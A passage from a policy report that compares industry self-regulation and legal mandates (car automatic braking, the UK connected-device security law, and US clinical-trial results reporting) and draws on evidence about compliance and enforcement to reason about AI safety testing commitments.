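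So far, the voluntary promise has put more automatic brakes on the road than the rule has, but it covered only basic versions. If the rule is scrapped, carmakers will have no legal duty to make the brakes work at higher speeds or at night, though safety ratings may still give them a reason to.

### Why the carmakers kept their promise

The carmakers' promise differed from Responsible Care in several ways, so two cases can't show which difference mattered most, though some of the details help.

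The deadline clearly had some effect. In 2023, General Motors fitted the brakes to 98% of its lighter vehicles, which were due to have them that year, but to only 6% of its heavier ones, which were not. Customers for large pickups may have cared less about the feature, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Chemical companies had no such deadline to miss, because Responsible Care did not specify how much pollution they had to cut or by when.

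Publishing each company's results made it easy to see who was behind. Fiat Chrysler, for example, had reached 14% when Toyota had reached 97%. Chemical emissions were public too, but the database did not include how much a plant produced, so a reader could not easily tell a badly run plant from a large one. King and Lenox had to combine the database with other records to make a fair comparison.

Car buyers also benefit from better brakes. IIHS counted pedestrian detection towards its safety awards, and Consumer Reports gave extra points to cars with automatic brakes as standard. This probably explains why many companies met the target early and exceeded its performance test. A factory's pollution, by contrast, harms nearby residents, who are usually not its customers.

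The effect of threatened regulation is harder to assess because both industries faced it. Consumer Reports warned in 2019 that if the slowest carmakers did not catch up, it would "signal the need for mandatory standards". In November 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write such a rule, and the last five companies met the target less than two years later. But Ford had gone from 6% to 91% by 2020, before Congress acted, and the approaching deadline could explain equally well why the last five met the target when they did. King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective voluntary programmes rely on impartial checks and on either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

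AI safety testing only partly meets these conditions. The Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing a framework but no measurable target for testing. Watchdogs grade developers by name, based mostly on what the developers choose to disclose. Business customers have shown little sign of demanding good test results, but the threat of regulation has become real in Europe and California.

King and Lenox warned that in many industries a study like theirs would be almost impossible, because companies do not have to report comparable data. They could measure the chemical companies' progress only because a law, separate from the voluntary programme, required every large plant to disclose its emissions each year. No law yet requires AI developers to publish the results of a common set of safety tests.

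## Connected devices in Britain: a voluntary code made law

The British case differs somewhat from those of the American chemical industry and the carmakers because the government turned part of a voluntary safety code into law. In 2018, it recommended thirteen security practices to companies that make internet-connected products for the home, such as cameras, door locks and baby monitors. It made three of them compulsory on 29 April 2024. More manufacturers then published a way to report security flaws, and the law probably caused much of the increase. There is far less evidence that manufacturers fix more of the flaws.

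### From thirteen guidelines to three duties

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport wrote the *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) with the National Cyber Security Centre. It covers the internet of things (IoT), meaning everyday objects that connect to the internet, and describes its guidelines as "widely considered good practice". SAFECode's *UK Releases Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security* lists the guidelines in order, and the first three are to avoid default passwords, have a policy for handling reports of flaws, and keep software updated. The code gave these three priority because they would improve security most in the short term.

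The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, with regulations made in 2023, turned parts of the voluntary code into legal duties. A device can no longer share a default password with every other device of its type. The manufacturer must publish a contact for reporting flaws and say when it will acknowledge a report and give status updates. It must also state the minimum period for which it will provide security updates, with an end date.

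The voluntary code called for companies to keep their software updated, but the law based on it only requires them to state how long they will provide updates. Of the law's requirements, only the password rule directly changes the product.

Importers and retailers have duties too. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives the maximum fine as £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the law. According to its *Consumer connectable product security regulations*, it can order a company to comply, stop selling a product or recall it, and can prosecute a company that ignores the order.

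### Reporting flaws before and after the law

The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, has published a survey of manufacturers every year since 2018. Researchers at the security firm Copper Horse identify the best-selling connected products at large retailers around the world, then check whether each manufacturer's website offers a way to report security flaws. They chose this measure because outsiders can see whether a company has adopted it, which is not true of most security measures.

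The share of manufacturers with a way to report flaws rose from 9.7% in 2018 to 13.3% in 2019, 18.9% in 2020 and 21.6% in 2021. The table shows the four surveys since then. The law took effect between the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

| Year | Manufacturers surveyed | Have a way to report flaws | Also say when they will respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 332 | 90 (27.1%) | 34 (10.2%) |
| 2023 | 446 | 107 (24.0%) | 42 (9.4%) |
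| 2024 | 458 | 163 (35.6%) | 97 (21.2%) |
| 2025 | 491 | 199 (40.5%) | 136 (27.7%) |

The share of manufacturers with a vulnerability disclosure policy fell in 2023 because the sample changed. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and Rogers, 2023) added 121 manufacturers, only six of which had a policy. Among the companies already in the survey, the share rose to 31.1%.

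The number of companies with a policy rose by 56 in 2024, the largest increase so far. The last column suggests that the law caused much of this increase, because the number of companies that also gave response times rose by 55. The law requires those times, and most policies left them out before it took effect. In 2025 the two numbers again rose by similar amounts, 36 and 39.

Some companies named the law as their reason. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* (Neve and Rogers, 2024) found references to it on the websites of more than a dozen companies, including TP-Link, Logitech and Yale. Casio gave people no way to report flaws in 2023, but by the next survey it had a page called "PSTI Report a Vulnerability", after the Act's initials.

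### How much of the increase the law explains

Adoption was already rising before 2024, by about 4.3 percentage points a year in the original sample between 2018 and 2023. If adoption in the wider sample had risen at that rate from 2023, it would have reached about 33% by 2025 instead of 41%, a difference of about 39 companies.

Neve and Rogers are more cautious, pointing out that the 2024 figure only returned to the trend they had projected for the original sample, about 35%. But that projection did not allow for the 121 companies added in 2023, almost all of them laggards. Catching up within a year with those companies included is more impressive than the comparison with the trend suggests.

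Changes in the sample can't explain the whole increase either. In 2024 the researchers removed 22 entries and added 34 companies. Even if all 34 had a policy, at least 21 companies already in the survey must have adopted one. (This allows for Dyson, which the 2023 survey wrongly listed as having none.)

Companies also had about four years' warning. IoT Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020) mentions plans for a British law, so some of the growth before the law took effect in 2024 may have been preparation for it. If so, comparing the years before and after 2024 understates the law's effect. But manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that the industry waits for the final legal text, which came in September 2023. They had a reason to say this because they wanted more time, but a large increase in the following year fits their account.

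Similar rules abroad are a better explanation for 2025 than for 2024. The EU adopted its Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024, so manufacturers could anticipate it even though it does not fully apply until December 2027. They could also anticipate Australia's rules, which match Britain's on reporting flaws and began in March 2026.

The best test would compare companies that sell in Britain with companies that don't. The survey does not divide companies this way, but the researchers checked the makers of popular products at several retailers. The table follows the same retailers over three years, using counts from Neve and Rogers and from Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*.

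| Makers with a way to report flaws | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three British retailers | 23 of 41 (56%) | 31 of 45 (69%) | 39 of 45 (87%) |
| Five EU retailers | 38 of 67 (57%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| Three US retailers | 22 of 58 (38%) | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

In the year the law took effect, the share rose by 13 percentage points at the British retailers, 5 at the EU ones and 7 at the American ones. This is consistent with the law working, but the British increase amounts to about six manufacturers, so it could easily be chance. The American retailers improved most in 2025, but mainly because of Walmart, where the researchers had cut the list from 29 manufacturers to 15, keeping the most popular brands. That probably removed many of the worst ones.

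The comparison may also understate the law's effect, because many of the same brands sell in all three markets. Once a company publishes a contact for British customers, anyone in the world can use it.

Manufacturers with headquarters in Europe, which are probably the most likely to sell in Britain, improved faster than others. Their share rose from 19% to 40% between 2023 and 2024, while the share for North American companies rose from 29% to 38% and for Asian ones from 25% to 34%. But European companies also had the most reason to prepare for the EU's law.

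Makers of business devices offer only a limited comparison, even though the Act does not cover some of these products, according to Wired-GOV. Of the 48 makers that Copper Horse tracks, 42 already had a policy in 2023, which left little room for improvement.

None of these comparisons is conclusive by itself. But without the law, it is harder to explain why more policies included response times and why companies cited the Act, so the law probably caused a good part of the increase.

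### Passwords and update periods

Of the studies here, only DSIT's checked all three practices, and it did so just before the law took effect. The researchers telephoned manufacturers and separately looked for public evidence on 70 companies.

| Practice | Companies that said all their products complied (of 33) | Companies that clearly complied, from public evidence (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 52% | 21% |
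| Contact for reporting flaws | 58% | 26% |
| Stated period of updates | 27% | 9% |

The companies' own answers were at least twice as favourable on every practice. Only 33 of the 394 manufacturers on the researchers' list took part, and some refused because they feared the consequences of admitting that they did not comply. Public evidence can instead understate compliance, because a device can have safe passwords without its maker saying so online. For about half of the 70 companies, the researchers could not find enough information to judge the update period. The contact for reporting flaws is the fairest comparison, because a company that does not publish one has not complied.

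Four months before the law took effect, the consumer group Which? found that more than half of mainstream smart products came with no information about updates (*Big brands leave consumers in the dark over smart product updates*). Within days of the law taking effect, Which? checked more than 120 brands and found that 23% had no published policy (STV News, *Big tech brands selling customers short on security*). The first figure is a share of products and the second is a share of brands, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Some brands promised only a year of updates (Which?, *How long will your smart tech last?*), which is legal because the Act sets no minimum.

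There is no good before-and-after evidence on passwords. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), a study of security advice, examined six devices and found no shared default password on any of them. It also cites an earlier study in which only 4.7% of 170 devices had a default password in their documentation. Shared default passwords may therefore have been fairly rare already, at least among products with proper manuals, which would have left the ban less to change.

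### The companies that still do not comply

In 2025, 292 of the 491 manufacturers still gave people no way to report flaws. The survey covers retailers around the world, so some of these companies may not sell in Britain and may not have been breaking British law.

Policies are most common among companies that make well-established types of product. Panesar and colleagues found one at 88% of television makers and 81% of Wi-Fi equipment makers, but at only 33% of companies that make security products and 20% of those in health and fitness. Companies new to the survey are also less likely to have a policy. Of the 68 that joined in 2025, 24% had one, up from 5% of those added in 2023.

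The retailer also matters. By 2025, all the popular manufacturers that the researchers checked at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a policy, compared with 60% at Amazon UK. Retailers seem to have pressed their suppliers to comply, and a manufacturer that might ignore a distant regulator has to take pressure from a major retailer seriously. Before the deadline, distributors or retailers had asked 23 of the 33 manufacturers in DSIT's telephone survey for information about compliance.

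This pressure is much weaker on online marketplaces, where sellers list their own goods. In *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech*, Which? judged that 248 of 282 listings (88%) broke the rule on update periods. Most of these products had no brand, and so no website on which to publish a policy. Which? had asked the government to make marketplaces responsible for the security of what they sell, but the government did not do so. Frontier AI developers would find it harder to stay anonymous, because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models.

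Some companies avoided the law by withdrawing products or features. On the day the law took effect, Hoover stopped new customers from enrolling in one of its apps. DSIT's researchers asked 31 manufacturers about the law's effects. Seven expected to sell non-compliant products outside Britain, and six expected to dispose of them.

### Little sign of enforcement

In its *Regulations*, OPSS promised businesses that it would be "pragmatic and proportionate" and take account of how new the law was. None of the enforcement actions it published for April 2025 to March 2026 was under the connected-devices law. They concerned products such as safety glass, plywood and toys. OPSS may still have persuaded some companies to comply without formal action.

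In August 2026, the government was still asking businesses for evidence for an interim review of the law, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026).

Compliance continued to improve anyway, probably because it took little work. A company can publish a contact and a timetable for replies on a single web page, so even a small chance of a fine, or of losing a retailer, may persuade it to comply. Manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that the requirements were generally simple, apart from stating an update period, which depends on how long their suppliers will support the parts. Compliance was also lowest for that requirement.

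### Whether reports lead to repairs

A contact is useful only if someone at the company reads the reports and fixes the flaws. None of the three duties requires the company to fix a flaw or sets a deadline for doing so.

Some of the new contacts did not work. Casio's page linked to a form that nobody outside the company could open because its permissions were wrong. Tefal printed a link to its policy in its product manuals, but by 2025 the link was dead. Citizen's policy covered the app for its smartwatch but not the watch. Panesar and colleagues found other new policies in the legal sections of websites, or only through a search engine, which suggests that the companies wrote them more to satisfy the law than to help people report flaws.

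The few figures on how companies handle reports are not encouraging. HackerOne, which manages flaw reports for other companies, publishes how often its clients respond within its recommended times. Peloton, which makes exercise equipment, met those times for 11% of reports, and the barbecue maker Weber for 33%. Weber seems to have adopted its policy because of laws like Britain's. These are only two companies, and some flaws, particularly in hardware, take a long time to investigate.

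Nobody has published figures on how many flaws manufacturers fixed before and after the law, or on whether criminals now break into fewer devices. Manufacturers very likely fixed some flaws because a researcher could finally reach the right person. But a company can count as a success in the survey even if it never answers a report.

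## Clinical trial results: a legal duty rarely enforced

Companies came to comply with Britain's rule on reporting security flaws without visible enforcement, probably because a single web page was enough. Publishing the results of a clinical trial takes more work, and the results can embarrass the trial's funder. American law has required publication for many trials since 2007, and a sponsor (the organisation responsible for a trial) now risks a fine of more than $10,000 for each day of delay. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, has never imposed that fine. Between 70% and 80% of the results due have now appeared, many of them late.

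### Why failed trials disappeared

A company whose drug fails in a trial has a commercial reason not to publish the result. In 2026, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" and said they had a duty to publish whatever the effect on their share price. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, a post by TranspariMED, which campaigns for the publication of trial results, says deliberate concealment is less of a problem at universities, where academics instead have little career incentive to write up a treatment that didn't work. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* adds that researchers may lack the resources to prepare a paper, and that editors are reluctant to publish some trials, especially those that stopped early.

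Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, studied trials behind the approval of drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions, including 101 trials that the 2007 law did not cover. Of those 101, all 72 with positive results were published in journals with a fair interpretation. Ten of the other 29 were never published, and seven were published with a misleading interpretation. A doctor who read every published article would have seen 91 trials, of which 79 (87%) looked successful, while the true share across all 101 was 71%.

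### Registration as the price of publication

Medical journals acted before Congress did. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* explains that from 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors required researchers to register a trial before enrolling participants if they wanted to publish it in a member journal.

The journals could require registration without any legal power because researchers want to publish in them. A sponsor has to register a trial before it knows the result, so it must register every trial it might later want to publish. If the drug fails and the sponsor doesn't report the results, the registry still shows that the trial took place.

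But the rule did not require sponsors to put results in the registry, and refusing to publish a trial does not punish a sponsor that wants to keep its results hidden. Journals also tolerated late registration. *Surgical trials and trial registers* examined trials in journals whose instructions required registration. Of the trials on the main US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, about three-quarters had been registered late, and only 12% had results posted there.

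### What the law requires

The 2007 law covers most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and medical devices, but not the earliest safety and feasibility studies. *Clinical trial registration and reporting* (Mayo-Wilson, Heyward and colleagues, 2018) sets out the main duties. A sponsor must register a trial on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and post results within 12 months of collecting the last data on the trial's main outcome. The results must include the main and secondary outcomes, deaths and all serious side effects, whether or not the treatment worked. A sponsor can hand these duties to the trial's lead researcher.

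For ten years, it was unclear which trials the law covered. A regulation called the Final Rule resolved most of the uncertainty in January 2017. It also extended the duty to post results to trials of products that the FDA had not approved, though their sponsors can apply for a delay. The maximum fine rises with inflation, and *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* gives a recent figure of $14,724 per study per day. At that rate, a sponsor that was a year late could owe about $5.4 million for a single trial.

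### Four in ten on time

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, *The Lancet*, 2020) is the most thorough test of the Final Rule. The three Oxford researchers downloaded the whole registry repeatedly between March 2018 and September 2019 and used the rule's criteria to identify trials whose results were due. They excluded trials whose status was unclear or that had permission to delay reporting, which left 4,209.

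| Results by September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted within the legal deadline | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The share on time had been flat since July 2018, so there was no sign that sponsors were gradually getting used to the rule.

Companies submitted 50% of their results on time, compared with 34% for universities, hospitals and other non-industry sponsors, and 31% for the US government (University of Oxford, 2020). The gap between experienced and inexperienced sponsors was wider. Sponsors with the most registered trials were on time for 66% of them, and those with the fewest for 21%. After adjusting for other differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues estimated that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of non-industry sponsors, and that the most experienced sponsors' odds were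 about twelve times those of the least experienced.

The study measured only whether results reached the registry, not whether sponsors in breach had published them in a journal or whether the posted data were good. Earlier research, however, found that results on ClinicalTrials.gov were often more complete than those in journals.

### What the duty achieved without fines

The timing of the reports is the best evidence that the law had some effect. DeVito and colleagues found that submissions rose sharply as the one-year deadline approached, especially among companies. There is no scientific reason for so many sponsors to report at that point, so the deadline must have prompted many of them.

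Reporting was also lower before the Final Rule. An earlier study that DeVito and colleagues cite found that sponsors reported 13.4% of trials within 12 months and 38.3% at any time. The increase since then probably overstates the rule's effect, because that study unavoidably included some trials that the law did not cover.

Many British universities register their trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, but very few of these trials fall under the American law that requires results to be reported. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found in October 2020 that about 90% of the universities' overdue trials had no results on the site. By comparison, American universities and hospitals reported results on time for a third of their trials, so even an unenforced duty seems to have increased reporting. However, the two groups ran different kinds of trials,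 and the British universities may have published their results elsewhere.

The law appears to have worked much better for trials that companies used to get a drug approved. Zou and colleagues found that sponsors had registered and reported all 41 trials in their sample that the law covered. Before the law, they had registered 64% and reported 10%. All six covered trials without positive results were published in journals, and only one had a misleading interpretation. The sample is small, and the journals' rule also encouraged registration. But a company waiting for FDA approval has good reason to follow the agency's rules, and the agency has already seen the data. In most other trials, the sponsor needs nothing from the FDA when the results are due.

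### The figures since 2019

A public tracker run by the same Oxford group counted results for 77.7% of trials in October 2023, according to Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*. TranspariMED reported that the figure was 78.5% by 2026. The FDA's own analysis that year was less favourable, finding no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covered. The two estimates differ partly because it is still hard to tell from the registry exactly which trials the law covers.

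The rise from 64% in 2019 could have happened without sponsors becoming more punctual. If they always reported 40% of trials on time and another 40% over the next few years, the total would climb towards 80% as the trials got older. A fair test would compare how many sponsors met the deadline each year. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that studies of drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 took more than a year on average to post results. Some sponsors may have had permission to delay, but the average is not evidence that meeting the deadline had become routine.

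### Warnings without a fine

Before the FDA fines a sponsor, it sends a preliminary warning called a Pre-Notice. If the sponsor does not respond adequately, the agency can issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance, which gives 30 days to correct the problem. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* gives the number of Pre-Notices, and FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists the formal notices and any fines.

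| Step | How often the FDA has used it |
|---|---|
| General reminder by email | More than 2,200 sponsors and researchers, on 30 March 2026 |
| Pre-Notice | 232 between 2013 and April 2026 |
| Formal notice | 8 between 2021 and July 2026 |
| Fine | None |

Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received noncompliance letters in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). If both letters were formal notices, there have now been ten such notices.

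DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. Anyone could look up an overdue trial, but the FDA almost never pursued one. In the earlier formula for when compliance pays, the fine F was therefore large, but p was close to zero.

The FDA told the Oxford researchers in 2018 that it wanted "voluntary compliance with the law without having to resort to legal action". It also has a practical excuse for rarely enforcing the law, because officials must examine each trial's files to establish that the law applies. In 2023 Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the agency to impose fines and to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year, more than it has sent in its history. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA agreed to publish its Pre-Notices but refused to commit to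 fines, citing its discretion.

### Do letters work?

Researchers used freedom of information requests to obtain 58 Pre-Notices that the FDA had sent by April 2021, all but one about missing results. Sponsors that then posted results did so in a median of three weeks, according to CenterWatch's *FDA should get far more aggressive about clinical trial reporting, study says*. More than 90% of recipients had supplied the missing information by August 2021.

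There was no control group, and some sponsors might have reported soon without a letter. That is unlikely to explain most of the responses, because the results were already overdue and the sponsors acted within weeks of being warned. But the FDA chose whom to warn, and most recipients were companies. None was a federal agency, although government sponsors had the worst record. The same letter might have had less effect on government sponsors.

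*Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* provides better evidence. It describes a randomised trial from 2014 in which researchers emailed reminders to investigators whose trials had finished. Six months later, 24% of the trials in the reminded group had results in the registry, compared with 14% in the control group. The reminders therefore caused about one in ten trials to report, but about three-quarters of the trials in the reminded group still had no results in the registry.

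If the FDA's emails of March 2026 had the same effect, they would produce about 300 extra sets of results from the more than 3,000 trials concerned. A message from a regulator may be more persuasive than one from a researcher, but the sponsors of these trials had already missed the deadline. The FDA has not published a count of the responses, and TranspariMED plans to do its own.

Some sponsors need more than one warning. Acceleron Pharma finished a trial in June 2017, so its results were due a year later. RAPS's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that the company ignored a Pre-Notice in July 2020. The FDA sent it the first ever formal notice in April 2021 and lists a response letter from that December. By July 2023, according to Public Citizen, four of the five sponsors with formal notices had complied.

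### Public trackers in America and Europe

The Oxford group's American tracker, which dates from 2018, lists every overdue trial and ranks sponsors. The Bennett Institute's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?* also shows how much the government could have collected in fines. Yet the share of results reported on time did not rise in the period DeVito and colleagues studied, so publishing the list did not by itself produce a quick improvement.

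A similar tracker seems to have done more in Europe. The EU required sponsors to post results within 12 months, with a final deadline of December 2016 for older trials. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, found that sponsors had posted results for only about half of the trials due. The researchers launched a website that ranked sponsors by name, and campaigners used it to press policymakers, who demanded change from universities and other institutions. According to the report-card study, these institutions then improved rapidly. The study credits the tracker and the political pressure together, and nobody has separated their effects. The American experience suggests that the tracker mattered mainly because it gave powerful people a list of sponsors to press.

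Europe's newer law allows fines, but Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) says they are rare. In France, for trials completed in 2021, companies had made 69% of the results public within three years, compared with 21% for public bodies.

An academic study that TranspariMED discussed in May 2026 found that half of the trials covered by this law did not comply with it. Twenty health groups complained to the European Medicines Agency, which began to publish reporting rates and let sponsors receive its automatic reminders by email. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% of trials with results due now lack them. The two figures are not comparable, because the agency counts only missing results, while a sponsor can also break the law by posting late or leaving out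 basic data. The agency's reminders never escalate to a formal warning.

### Which sponsors responded to what

Large, experienced drug companies responded best to the legal duty, even though it was rarely enforced. They have staff who handle regulatory paperwork, and a missed deadline could complicate their other dealings with the FDA. But the most experienced sponsors still missed the deadline for a third of their trials.

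Universities and small sponsors more often needed someone to contact them or put pressure on their managers. For many of them the problem was probably neglect, which a reminder can fix with fairly little effort. Being named on a public list had little effect unless a funder, politician or regulator followed up.

The sponsors most resistant to reporting are harder to identify, but they include companies. DeVito and colleagues found that once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than a non-industry sponsor to leave it unreported. Some of these companies may have closed or lost the staff who ran the trial, while others may be hiding a bad result. The FDA wrote to Duchesnay again in October, after an earlier letter about a trial of its drug for morning sickness in pregnant teenagers. The FDA has never imposed a fine, so nobody knows whether one would make such companies report.

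An AI regulator could follow up on missed deadlines much more easily than the FDA, which has to pursue thousands of trial sponsors. Only a handful of developers train frontier models, so an official could spend one afternoon writing to every developer that had missed a deadline.
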